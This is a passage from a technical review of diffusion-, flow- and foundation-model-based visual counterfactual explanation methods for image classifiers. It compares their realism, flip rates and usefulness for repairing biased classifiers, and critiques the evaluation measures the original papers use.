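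If the gradients are perpendicular, $u = 0.87v + 0.5w$, so the larger component comes from the classifier under study. But if $v$ is mostly noise and the diffusion model removes it, most of the visible edit comes from the helper. This can happen: when Väth and colleagues tested an untrained network, the helper alone added leopard features.

The main scores in the DVCE paper come from a robust classifier, which needs no helper, so they do not test the cone. DVCE's FID was 17.6, compared with 25.6 for Boreiko and colleagues' L1.5 search over pixels and 27.9 for Blended Diffusion, a text-driven image editor that Augustin and colleagues adapted for the purpose. Participants in a 20-person study found meaningful target-class features in 62.0 per cent of DVCE's edits, 48.4 per cent of the L1.5 edits and 38.7 per cent of Blended Diffusion's. They judged only 34.7 per cent of DVCE's edits realistic,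 against 52.2 per cent for Blended Diffusion, which had the worst FID. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants rated an image as realistic whether or not it showed the target class.

A later comparison was less favourable to DVCE. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) used DVCE to explain an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a task for which it needs the helper. DVCE's FID was 23.9, slightly worse than the 22.4 they measured for the L1.5 search on a robust classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods explained different classifiers, but DVCE's lead in realism did not carry over to the case for which its designers added the cone.

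### Filtering an attack through the diffusion model

ACE, the 2023 method by Jeanneret and colleagues, needs no second classifier. It runs a standard adversarial attack on the photograph but places a diffusion model between the image and the classifier:

$$\min_{x'}\;\ell(F_\tau(x'),k)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to $x'$ and removes it again. If the attack adds a pattern that the filter removes, the pattern never reaches the classifier and so does not lower the loss. Changes that survive denoising, such as a raised lip, can still lower it. ACE sends the gradient back through every denoising step, without DiME's shortcut. To limit the computation, it uses only 5 denoising steps out of 50 for CelebA. An explanation takes about 500 network iterations, which makes ACE 3.6 times faster than DiME.

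The filter can still alter the woman's hair while the attack changes her mouth. ACE therefore marks the regions that the attack changed most and denoises the image a second time. At each step, it replaces everything outside the marked regions with an equally noisy copy of the original photograph. The final image matches the photograph exactly outside those regions, as in ExplainGAN.

Jeanneret and colleagues also ran the second pass without copying anything back:

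| Second pass | Split FID, smile | Split FID, age | Flip rate, smile | Flip rate, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing copied from the original | 10.30 | 9.09 | 99.97% | 99.77% |
| Original copied outside the mask | 3.97 | 4.62 | 99.86% | 99.35% |

This comparison separates the effects better than the one between DiME and DiVE, because the generator and the attack stay the same. Keeping the original pixels reduced split FID by more than half on smiles and by about half on age, while flipping the classifier's decision almost as often. Redrawing the whole photograph therefore degrades it, even when the generator is a diffusion model.

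However, the filter protects against noise less well than it appears to. Its five light steps may leave subtle patterns in place, which could explain why so few of ACE's edits fooled a second classifier in the synthetic test by Bender, Kunz and colleagues.

### Diffusion in a compressed space

Farid and colleagues brought compression back to save time. Their method, LDCE, uses latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. An autoencoder compresses the image into a code, and the diffusion model works on that code. For a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, Stable Diffusion's code is a grid of 4,096 numbers, one for every 48 numbers in the image, compared with one for every 384 in DiVE.

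When Farid and colleagues ran a plain gradient search on an autoencoder's code, without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible adversarial changes. This suggests that better compression could not have fully fixed the early methods, because a code large enough to hold fine detail can also hold adversarial noise.

LDCE filters that noise by comparing the classifier's gradient with the diffusion model's predictions for the target class. The diffusion model makes two noise predictions, one with the class name and one without it. The difference between them indicates how the image should change to look more like the class. LDCE measures the angle between this difference and the classifier's gradient at each position in the grid, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle exceeds a threshold.

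Farid and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Version of LDCE | Flip rate | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Filter, diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes | 83.1% | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| Filter, diffusion model guided by text | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.5 |

The filter lowered the flip rate by about 15 points with either model, but it clearly improved FID only with the model trained on ImageNet itself. Some of the lost flips may have been adversarial and worth removing, but others may have revealed real faults in the classifier. If a smile classifier relied on a copyright tag, Stable Diffusion's representation of a smile would probably not include the tag, so the filter would tend to block the gradients that could expose the problem.

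The compression also increases the distance between the edited image and the original. LDCE's edits had an average L2 distance of 41 or 42, compared with 24 for DVCE. Farid and colleagues attribute the difference to fine detail that the decoder fills in. They consider this detail unimportant, though it might matter on an X-ray.

LDCE saves a modest amount of time. On one graphics card, Farid and colleagues measured 156 seconds for a batch of four LDCE counterfactuals, 210 seconds for four from DVCE and 184 seconds for a single one from ACE. DiME's computation time comes from generating so many clean images. Its shortcut is designed to avoid sending gradients through the whole denoising process, although Farid and colleagues write that DiME does this, like ACE.

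### Confining the edit to one region

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) object that recent methods change too many things in an image at once. In their example, a counterfactual that turns a jay into a bulbul alters the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so no one could tell from it why the label changed.

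Their method, RCSB, fixes a region $R$ before the search begins and leaves everything else untouched:

$$(1-R)\odot x'=(1-R)\odot x.$$

ACE's mask depends on where the attack changed the image, whereas RCSB lets the user choose the region. A user could restrict one edit to the jay's head and another to its body. RCSB's generator is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models, trained to fill holes in photographs. It starts from the photograph with the hole filled with noise, so the classifier's input is always clean outside the hole.

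Sobieski and colleagues built the method up in stages, using about 2,000 images and edits between zebras and sorrel horses with the whole animal inside the region:

| Version, each adding to the one above | FID |
|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient on the partly noisy image | 46.4 |
| Gradient on an estimate of the clean image | 27.5 |
| Gradient smoothed over successive steps | 23.1 |
| Gradient scaled by the length of the first one | 20.2 |
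| Start from a partly noised original instead of a fully noised region | 16.1 |

Giving the classifier a clean image produced the largest gain, which is consistent with DiME's ablation. Keeping some of the original image inside the region lowered FID by a further 4.1 points, though smaller edits also lower this FID.

In the main tests, RCSB chose the regions automatically. It computed a heat map for the classifier's decision, added up the values within small square cells, and selected cells from the highest total down until they covered a set share of the image.

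| Method | FID, zebra and sorrel | Flip rate | FID, Egyptian and Persian cats | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 33.1 | 57.8% | 46.6 | 98.5% |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 8.0 | 94.7% | 23.0 | 100% |
| RCSB, 30% of the image | 13.0 | 99.7% | 41.1 | 100% |

The paper's claim of an FID up to four times better matches the scores of 33.1 and 8.0. But DVCE could change the whole image, while RCSB could change only a tenth of it. When RCSB could change 30 per cent, its lead on cats shrank to 5.5 points. The difference in editable area doesn't explain the flip rates as easily, because restricting an edit should make it harder to change the label.

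Comparisons with ACE and LDCE are less reliable. Sobieski and colleagues list the same scores for them as the original papers, with FIDs between 67.7 and 121.7. All the flip rates for ACE and LDCE are whole percentages, as sets of 100 images would produce, while many of the rates for RCSB and DVCE are not. If ACE and LDCE were scored on far fewer images, their FIDs are inflated. That would explain why LDCE looks much worse than DVCE in this table, although it beat DVCE when Farid and colleagues tested both on 10,000 photographs.

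If only a fixed region can change, a user knows that something inside it changed the label. But an edit to the jay's head may still alter the beak, colour and eye together. The automatic version also has the heat map's weaknesses. For example, if the map doesn't highlight a watermark, the search cannot change it.

### Flow matching and concept layers

In flow matching, a network learns the velocity that moves each point along a path from noise to data. Following the path backwards turns an image back into noise. *LeapFactual* (2025) applies flow matching to the latent codes of a VAE or GAN, so it keeps the compression that DiME avoided.

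*LeapFactual* trains its network on codes and the labels that the classifier gives them. If $z_0$ is random noise and $z_1$ is the code of an image with label $c$, the network learns to predict $z_1-z_0$ at points on the line between them. To edit the woman's photograph, *LeapFactual* first moves her code part of the way towards noise under the label "not smiling", which removes some of what distinguishes that class. It then moves the code away from noise under the label "smiling". It repeats these two steps until the classifier's label changes.

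The search uses the classifier's labels and not its gradients, so it avoids both adversarial gradients and the flat regions that stall other searches. It can also work with labels from human judges. However, the changes it makes are less closely tied to the features the classifier uses. The network learns how images labelled "smiling" differ from the others, so if the people in those images also tend to wear lipstick, it may add lipstick even when this has no effect on the classifier's output.

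On handwritten digits, *LeapFactual* reached the target class in 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with 82.8 per cent for a gradient search in the same VAE and 94.2 per cent for a conditional generator. *LeapFactual* ran both of these comparisons itself and modified the conditional generator. It also measured closeness to the VAE's reconstruction of each digit, so the measure excludes any detail lost in reconstruction. The face test avoids this problem because a GAN generated the 1,024 "originals", whose exact codes were therefore already available. After twenty passes, 99.3 per cent of the faces had changed class according to CLIP, an image-text matching model used in place of a human judge. The face test included no rival method and does not show how well *LeapFactual* would preserve a real photograph.

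An optional extra stage pushes the code further into the target class after the label flips, which produces stronger counterfactuals. The team tried both ordinary and stronger counterfactuals as additional training data for a galaxy classifier that had learned from a fifth of the available images and was 81.1 per cent accurate. Adding the ordinary ones lowered accuracy to 79.7 per cent, while adding the stronger ones raised it to 82.4. Training on all the real images gave 85.3. The ordinary counterfactuals probably lowered accuracy because they stop at the weak classifier's boundary, where many do not yet look like the class they are labelled as.

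Applying this approach to uncompressed images would require a lot of computation. The paper lists the size of the latent space as a limitation, because training the flow takes much more computation with larger codes.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) removes the separate classifier. Its method, C-VCE, inserts a layer of named concepts, such as facial attributes, into the middle of the denoising network. The network predicts these concepts from the noisy image, and a user can switch one on or off. At each step, C-VCE compares the noise predicted with the new concepts to the noise predicted without them, and moves the image in the direction of the difference. A mask computed during the same pass limits the edit to relevant regions, so C-VCE does not need ACE's second pass.

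The paper claims flip rates on CelebA that match or exceed those of methods relying on separate classifiers for noisy images, with results closer to the original. It presents the need for such classifiers as a weakness of existing diffusion methods, but DiME and DVCE had already removed that need in 2022 by estimating a clean image. Unlike those two methods, C-VCE explains a model designed for the purpose, as *Clarity* does, rather than a classifier that a developer already has.

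## Checking that the explanations show what the classifier relies on

An edit can look real, stay close to the original image and flip the label, yet still misrepresent what the classifier relies on. To test for this directly, researchers need to know beforehand which features the classifier relies on, so they usually train it on data with a planted bias.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on smiling men and unsmiling women. In edits towards "smiling", gender changed in 12 per cent of cases with Progressive Exaggeration, 22 per cent with DiVE and 29 per cent with xGEM+. Rodríguez and colleagues compare these rates with a "ground truth" of 0.75, so even the best method seems to reveal less than half of the bias.

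### What the figure of 0.75 measures

The 0.75 is the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, and it does not follow that 75 per cent of counterfactuals should change gender.

Suppose the classifier gives an unsmiling woman a logit of −3 for "smiling", an ordinary smile adds 2, and a man's face adds 5. The classifier then mislabels every woman with an ordinary smile, because her logit is −1, but correctly labels every smiling man. The accuracy gap on smiling faces is therefore 1, the largest possible. But a search can flip the unsmiling woman's label by drawing a smile slightly more than 1.5 times as strong as an ordinary one. That changes much less of the face than turning her into a man, so a search that correctly found the nearest counterfactual would never change gender and would score 0 against a "ground truth" of 1.

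An edit can also change gender because of the generator. With the unbiased classifier, whose accuracy gap was only 0.04, gender still changed in 7 to 13 per cent of edits towards "smiling". A fairer measure is how much the rate rises when the biased classifier replaces the unbiased one:

| Rise in gender changes | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits towards "smiling" | 5 points | 16 points | 12 points |
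| Edits towards "not smiling" | 27 points | 18 points | 29 points |

All three methods respond to the planted bias, and DiVE responds slightly more than Progressive Exaggeration in both directions. xGEM+ responds most in one direction and least in the other, so the test does not produce a clear ranking.

The methods also seem to have succeeded on different faces. In the "smiling" edits for the biased classifier, 89 per cent of DiVE's results showed men and 22 per cent had changed gender, so at least 67 per cent of the original photographs showed men. For Progressive Exaggeration, 52 per cent of the results showed men and 12 per cent had changed gender, so at most 64 per cent of the originals showed men. If nearly all the changes were from woman to man, as the planted bias would suggest, the share was closer to 40 per cent. Edits to a photograph of a man can reveal little of this bias, because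 he already has the feature that pushes the classifier towards "smiling". A better comparison would use only faces for which every method changed the classifier's answer.

### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues object to the planted-bias test for a different reason. It links two attributes completely and assumes that all the others are independent, whereas in the real CelebA labels many attributes correlate with smiling to varying degrees. Their alternative, Correlation Difference, checks whether the edits reproduce these weaker correlations.

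Let $q$ be the attribute that the edit targets and $a$ any other attribute. For each successful edit, the oracle $O$ records the change

$$\delta_a(x)=O_a(x')-O_a(x),$$

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. Let $c_{qa}$ be the correlation between the two attributes in the training labels, and $c'_{qa}$ the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ across all successful edits. Then

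$$\text{CD}=\sum_a|c_{qa}-c'_{qa}|.$$

A lower score is better. If smiling and lipstick have a correlation of 0.3 in the labels but only 0.1 in the edits, lipstick adds 0.2 to the total.

DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE, with its search extended to 100 steps, scored 2.36. Averaged over the 39 attributes other than smiling, the error was 0.059 for DiME and 0.061 for DiVE. On the same task, DiME's FID was 3.17 and DiVE's was 36.8. The diffusion model made the images far more realistic but hardly improved how well the edits matched the correlations. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that DiME's lower count of changed attributes misleadingly makes it look superior.

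Correlation Difference has its own weakness, which is that it compares the edits with the dataset's labels and not with the classifier. Two smile classifiers trained on CelebA could differ, with one using lipstick and the other looking only at the mouth. The label correlations are the same for both, so an explainer that correctly left lipstick alone for the mouth-only classifier would score worse than one that added it. An explainer that ignored the classifier and made every face look like a typical smiling celebrity might score very well. The near-tie between DiME and DiVE is therefore good evidence that better images do not automatically reproduce more of the data's correlations, but weaker evidence about which method describes the classifier better.

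### A smoothed copy, repainting and locks

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues presented in 2025, tries to improve explanation fidelity through the search itself. For each photograph it works as follows:

1. Before any search, train a smooth copy of the classifier. The copy learns to reproduce the original's outputs on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images, and it learns to avoid extreme confidence. It also uses smoother activation functions.
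2. Add noise to the photograph, remove it with a diffusion model, and move the image in the direction that lowers the copy's score for the current class.
3. Block changes that earlier counterfactuals for this photograph have already used.
4. Repaint regions with the original pixels, so that the edit stays confined to a few places.
5. Run the original classifier, and return to step 2 if its label has not flipped.

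If $\hat f$ is the smooth copy, $d$ one denoising step and $\varepsilon$ the added noise, the update in step 2 is

$$z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,\nabla\big(\hat f\circ d\circ\dots\circ d\big)(z+\varepsilon),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the step size. Smoothing is meant to keep this non-convex search out of small hollows that say little about how the classifier behaves elsewhere. ACE also repaints, but only after its search has finished, so its final repainting can undo some of what made the edit work. SCE repaints at every step and therefore searches only among sparse edits.

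The locks in step 3 prohibit similar directions instead of penalising them as DiVE does. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the next one must keep it and might remove the hat. Finally, SCE groups similar edits from the whole dataset and lists those with the largest average change first.

SCE requires the original classifier's label to flip, but it uses a copy of that classifier to guide its search. Any such search can miss a narrow shortcut that only the original uses.

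### Three measures of a useful explanation

Bender and colleagues measure whether an edit depends on one network's quirks by training another copy of the original classifier from a different random starting point. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that also flip this copy:

$$\text{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}.$$

The diversity score compares the attribute changes in two counterfactuals for the same photograph. It is 0 if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions.

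Gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. The repair procedure, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), gives each counterfactual to a teacher who knows the correct answer. If adding a copyright tag to an unsmiling face flips the label to "smiling", the teacher sees that the person is still not smiling. The edited image then joins the training data with the label "not smiling". If the edit added a real smile, the teacher discards it. After retraining, the researchers test the classifier on data without the planted correlation and compute

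$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}.$$

Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent removes half the errors, so it counts as a gain of 50 per cent. The teacher in these experiments is a program with access to the correct labels, so nobody has to judge thousands of images. However, the result depends on knowing which feature is spurious.

In one test, Bender and colleagues added something like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs and made it correlate with smiling. All scores in the table are percentages. FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME.

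| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 30.9 | 69.6 |

DiME flipped most labels, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over to the copy, and its two edits per photograph changed essentially the same things. Retraining on DiME's edits removed 3 per cent of the classifier's errors, compared with 70 per cent for SCE. ACE flipped far fewer labels than DiME, but retraining on its edits removed a much larger share of the errors, so flip rate was a poor guide to usefulness here.

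### Where SCE does worse

The non-adversarial rate ignores failed attempts, so multiplying it by the flip rate gives a better idea of how often a developer gets a usable edit. The table shows how many of every 100 attempts flip both the classifier and the copy.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 97.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Blond hair | 41.0 | 59.0 | 39.2 | 89.0 |
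| Smile with tag | 19.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 94.0 |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 32.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 42.5 |
| Synthetic squares | 3.4 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 96.1 |
| Tumour in tissue images | 16.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.0 |

SCE comes first on five tasks and last on plain smiles, where it flips only 81 per cent of labels and the other methods flip at least 99 per cent. Plain smiles are also the task on which most earlier papers compared their methods. The locks may cause SCE's low flip rate. If the rate includes the second counterfactual for each photograph, that counterfactual has to change the label without using what the first one changed, and a good smile classifier may respond to little besides the smile. SCE's diversity on this task is 72.9, compared with 42.4 for DiME, so SCE may lose some flips because its counterfactuals are more varied.

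The comparison may also favour SCE, because SCE searches for edits on one distilled copy of the classifier and the test uses another, while DiME and ACE search on the original. The two copies come from different training runs, but both learn from the original's outputs and may miss the same narrow quirks. An edit that works on SCE's copy has therefore already passed a check similar to the test. The test would also count a real but narrow shortcut as adversarial if copying tends to erase it.

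Gain does not involve a second copy, and SCE had the highest gain in all four settings where Bender and colleagues measured it. The rate at which edits change the dominant feature does not involve a copy either, but SCE did not always lead on this measure. On the tagged faces, SCE scored 81.7 per cent and FastDiME 86.6, and with the vision transformer, SCE and ACE both scored 100.

### What each part of SCE contributes

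Bender and colleagues removed the parts of SCE one at a time on the synthetic squares, where the classifier relies on the background's brightness when it should use the brightness of a small square.

| Part removed | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Repainting and sparsity penalty | 100.0 | 93.6 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
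| Smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Locks | 98.0 | 89.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Without smoothing, the search almost never succeeds. ACE, which uses a diffusion model and repainting but no smoothing, flipped only 3.4 per cent of labels on the same images, so the failure doesn't seem to be specific to SCE's code. This supports the plateau explanation that Theobald and colleagues proposed for their digits, since a smoother classifier gives the search a slope to follow where the original is flat. The other scores in the smoothing row mean little because they come from a handful of successful edits.

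Removing the locks cut diversity from 95.5 to 7.4, and removing the repainting cut it by as much. SCE enforces its locks partly by repainting regions, so the lock on the pixels fails without repainting. Removing the locks lowered gain by only 3.5 points. With a single planted shortcut, one good counterfactual per image is nearly enough to repair the classifier. Diversity should matter more for classifiers with several faults.

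Squares are also an easy case for this design because the square and the background occupy separate regions, so a mask can change one without the other. A face's age or the lighting in a photograph has no separate region to lock. The ablation is therefore weak evidence of how well the locks work on faces.

### Edits along named directions

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues wrote in 2026, tackles features that overlap in the image. Their method, DiDAE, starts from a foundation model, a large network such as CLIP that turns any image into a general-purpose list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in that space, ideally one for each concept, such as hair colour. To edit an image, DiDAE changes the amount $c_k$ of one concept and leaves the rest of the representation alone:

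$$z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k.$$

The new amount $c'_k$ is the highest or lowest value in a validation set, so the edit is visible but stays within the range of real images for that concept. A diffusion decoder then turns $z'$ back into a picture, using stored noise from the original to keep details such as pose and layout. To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE fits a linear copy of it to the foundation model's numbers and uses this copy only to determine whether to raise or lower the concept.

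DiDAE needs no gradient search, so it made about 14 hair-colour counterfactuals per second on one graphics card, while SCE took about 50 seconds for each. Hair colour in this test correlated strongly with gender, which makes the two easy to confuse. SCE's edits flipped both the classifier and a copy 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent for DiDAE. But DiDAE's edits were more diverse (71.8 against 22.8) and led to a larger gain (35.5 against 23.4). SCE's figures come from a single run, because each run takes days. DiDAE's dictionary for faces also came from annotated attributes, which had already separated hair colour from gender, and SCE did not have this help.

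The 2026 paper reports that SCE, its authors' earlier method, often flips hair-colour labels by painting masks and textures on faces, and it attributes SCE's high transfer scores to such edits. A pattern with no clear meaning can fool the classifier, its copy and the oracle, so scores computed with those networks would not detect it. In 2025, the SCE paper had presented heavy make-up and a black outline around a face as two different ways of reducing a smile, and as evidence of useful variety. Similar effects can thus be interpreted as a discovery about the classifier or as damage to the image, and the transfer test cannot distinguish between the two.

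Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore trust gain most, arguing that a meaningless edit teaches the classifier nothing. That seems too strong. Adversarial training also works by adding misleading patterns with the correct label, and it does change which features a network uses. Gains also vary a great deal between the two papers, even on the same kind of synthetic squares:

| Method | Gain, 2025 paper | Gain, 2026 paper (mean of four runs) |
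|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 69.1 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 90.6 |

SCE leads in both, but its advantage over DiME shrinks from 84 points to about 22. In the 2026 runs, only 8 per cent of DiME's attempts flipped the predictions of both the classifier and the copy, yet retraining on its edits removed more than two thirds of the errors. Gain evidently depends on the retraining set-up as well as on the explanations.

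DiDAE also includes a stricter check for individual edits. An edit counts as a verified flip only if the real classifier changes its label on the finished picture and the intended concept moved in the intended direction, as measured by the foundation model. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats and planted a shortcut, the jet of water that fireboats spray. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped the linear copy 444 times and the real classifier 109 times, and 92 of those 109 flips passed the full check. A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" would have ranked second by the linear copy alone, with 309 flips, but only 4 flips passed the full check.

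On two unaltered ImageNet classes, freight cars and passenger cars, the same procedure suggested that the classifier treats a view along rail tracks as a sign of a freight car. Retraining the classifier to rely less on the tracks raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. The finding needs some caution because many of the edits recomposed the entire scene instead of adding tracks, and the paper's first author judged which directions were spurious. The check also depends on the foundation model, so it cannot reveal a cue that the classifier uses but the foundation model does not represent.

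### Do counterfactuals help to repair classifiers?

If gain matters most, CFKD should also compare well with repair methods that use no counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-implemented CFKD and four other ways of correcting biased classifiers. Two of the four, Group DRO and DFR, are standard methods that use no explanations. Group DRO trains for the worst-performing group, and DFR retrains only the final layer on balanced data. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in the network that represents the unwanted feature. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for using it.

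Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions hard, with little data and a strong spurious correlation that persists in the validation set. If 98 per cent of 200 validation images follow the shortcut, only four test the classifier without it, and a single mistake changes the accuracy on those four by 25 percentage points. Developers would then choose settings largely by chance, and Delzer and Bender report that model selection did become unreliable.

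CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently, and the explanation-based methods generally beat the others. All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps to find groups of images that a classifier treats in the same way. SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups.

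This is encouraging evidence that counterfactuals have a practical use, but it is not independent, since Bender also helped devise CFKD and SCE. The study compares repair methods rather than explainers, so it does not show which kind of counterfactual describes a classifier most accurately. CFKD also needs a teacher who can tell a real change of class from a spurious one, which almost anyone could do for smiles but which takes a specialist for tumours.

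### Leaving out the classifier

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, generate edits without using a classifier. They argue that a classifier can steer edits towards its own biases and shortcuts instead of realistic differences between the classes. However, a developer looking for faults in a classifier wants to find those biases.

Their method takes two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each scan into a code for StyleGAN2, and a further network splits the code into a common part $c$, which both sets share, and a salient part $s$, which is specific to one set. To add a tumour to a healthy scan $x$, the method combines its common part with the salient part of a tumour scan $y$:

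$$x'=G(c_x+s_y).$$

Goyal and colleagues similarly swapped regions between two real bird images, but they used the classifier to choose the regions. Here, two training penalties determine what the method swaps. One penalises common parts that reveal which set a scan came from, and the other penalises those from which a network can predict the salient part. Adding the second penalty raised the share of swapped scans that received the intended label from a separate classifier from 63.8 to 93.9 per cent. A last stage adjusts the generator's internal features to restore fine detail.

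He and Gori use a classifier only to score the results. In the main comparison, 95.3 per cent of edits that added a tumour flipped the classifier's label, as did 91.4 per cent of edits that removed one. The figures for ACE were 97.7 and 89.5 per cent, respectively. He and Gori's method produced images with the lowest FID in both directions, and each image took a quarter of a second, compared with about 21 seconds for ACE.

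These edits are good, but they explain the difference between two sets of images, not a classifier. Suppose one hospital's classifier recognises tumours and another's recognises a scanner mark that appears on most tumour scans. The method would produce the same edits for both, because it uses neither classifier to make them. If the swap transferred both the tumour and the mark, both classifiers would change their labels, and the high flip rate would not show which feature either one used. In the planted-bias test, replacing the unbiased smile classifier with the biased one would leave every edit unchanged, as long as the method learned from the same two sets of faces.

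The split is not unique, even as an account of the data. He and Gori say that their method is not identifiable without strong assumptions, meaning that different divisions into common and salient parts can fit the same images. They also say that it cannot discover causes. Some class information remained in the common part, from which a simple classifier distinguished healthy scans from tumour scans 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a clean split.

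A developer could still use the edits to test classifiers, by giving the same swapped scans to several classifiers and examining those they label differently. If a radiologist confirms that an edit added a convincing tumour and changed nothing else, a classifier that still labels the scan healthy has missed the tumour. To find out what that classifier relies on instead, the developer would need a search that uses its gradients, or at least its outputs.
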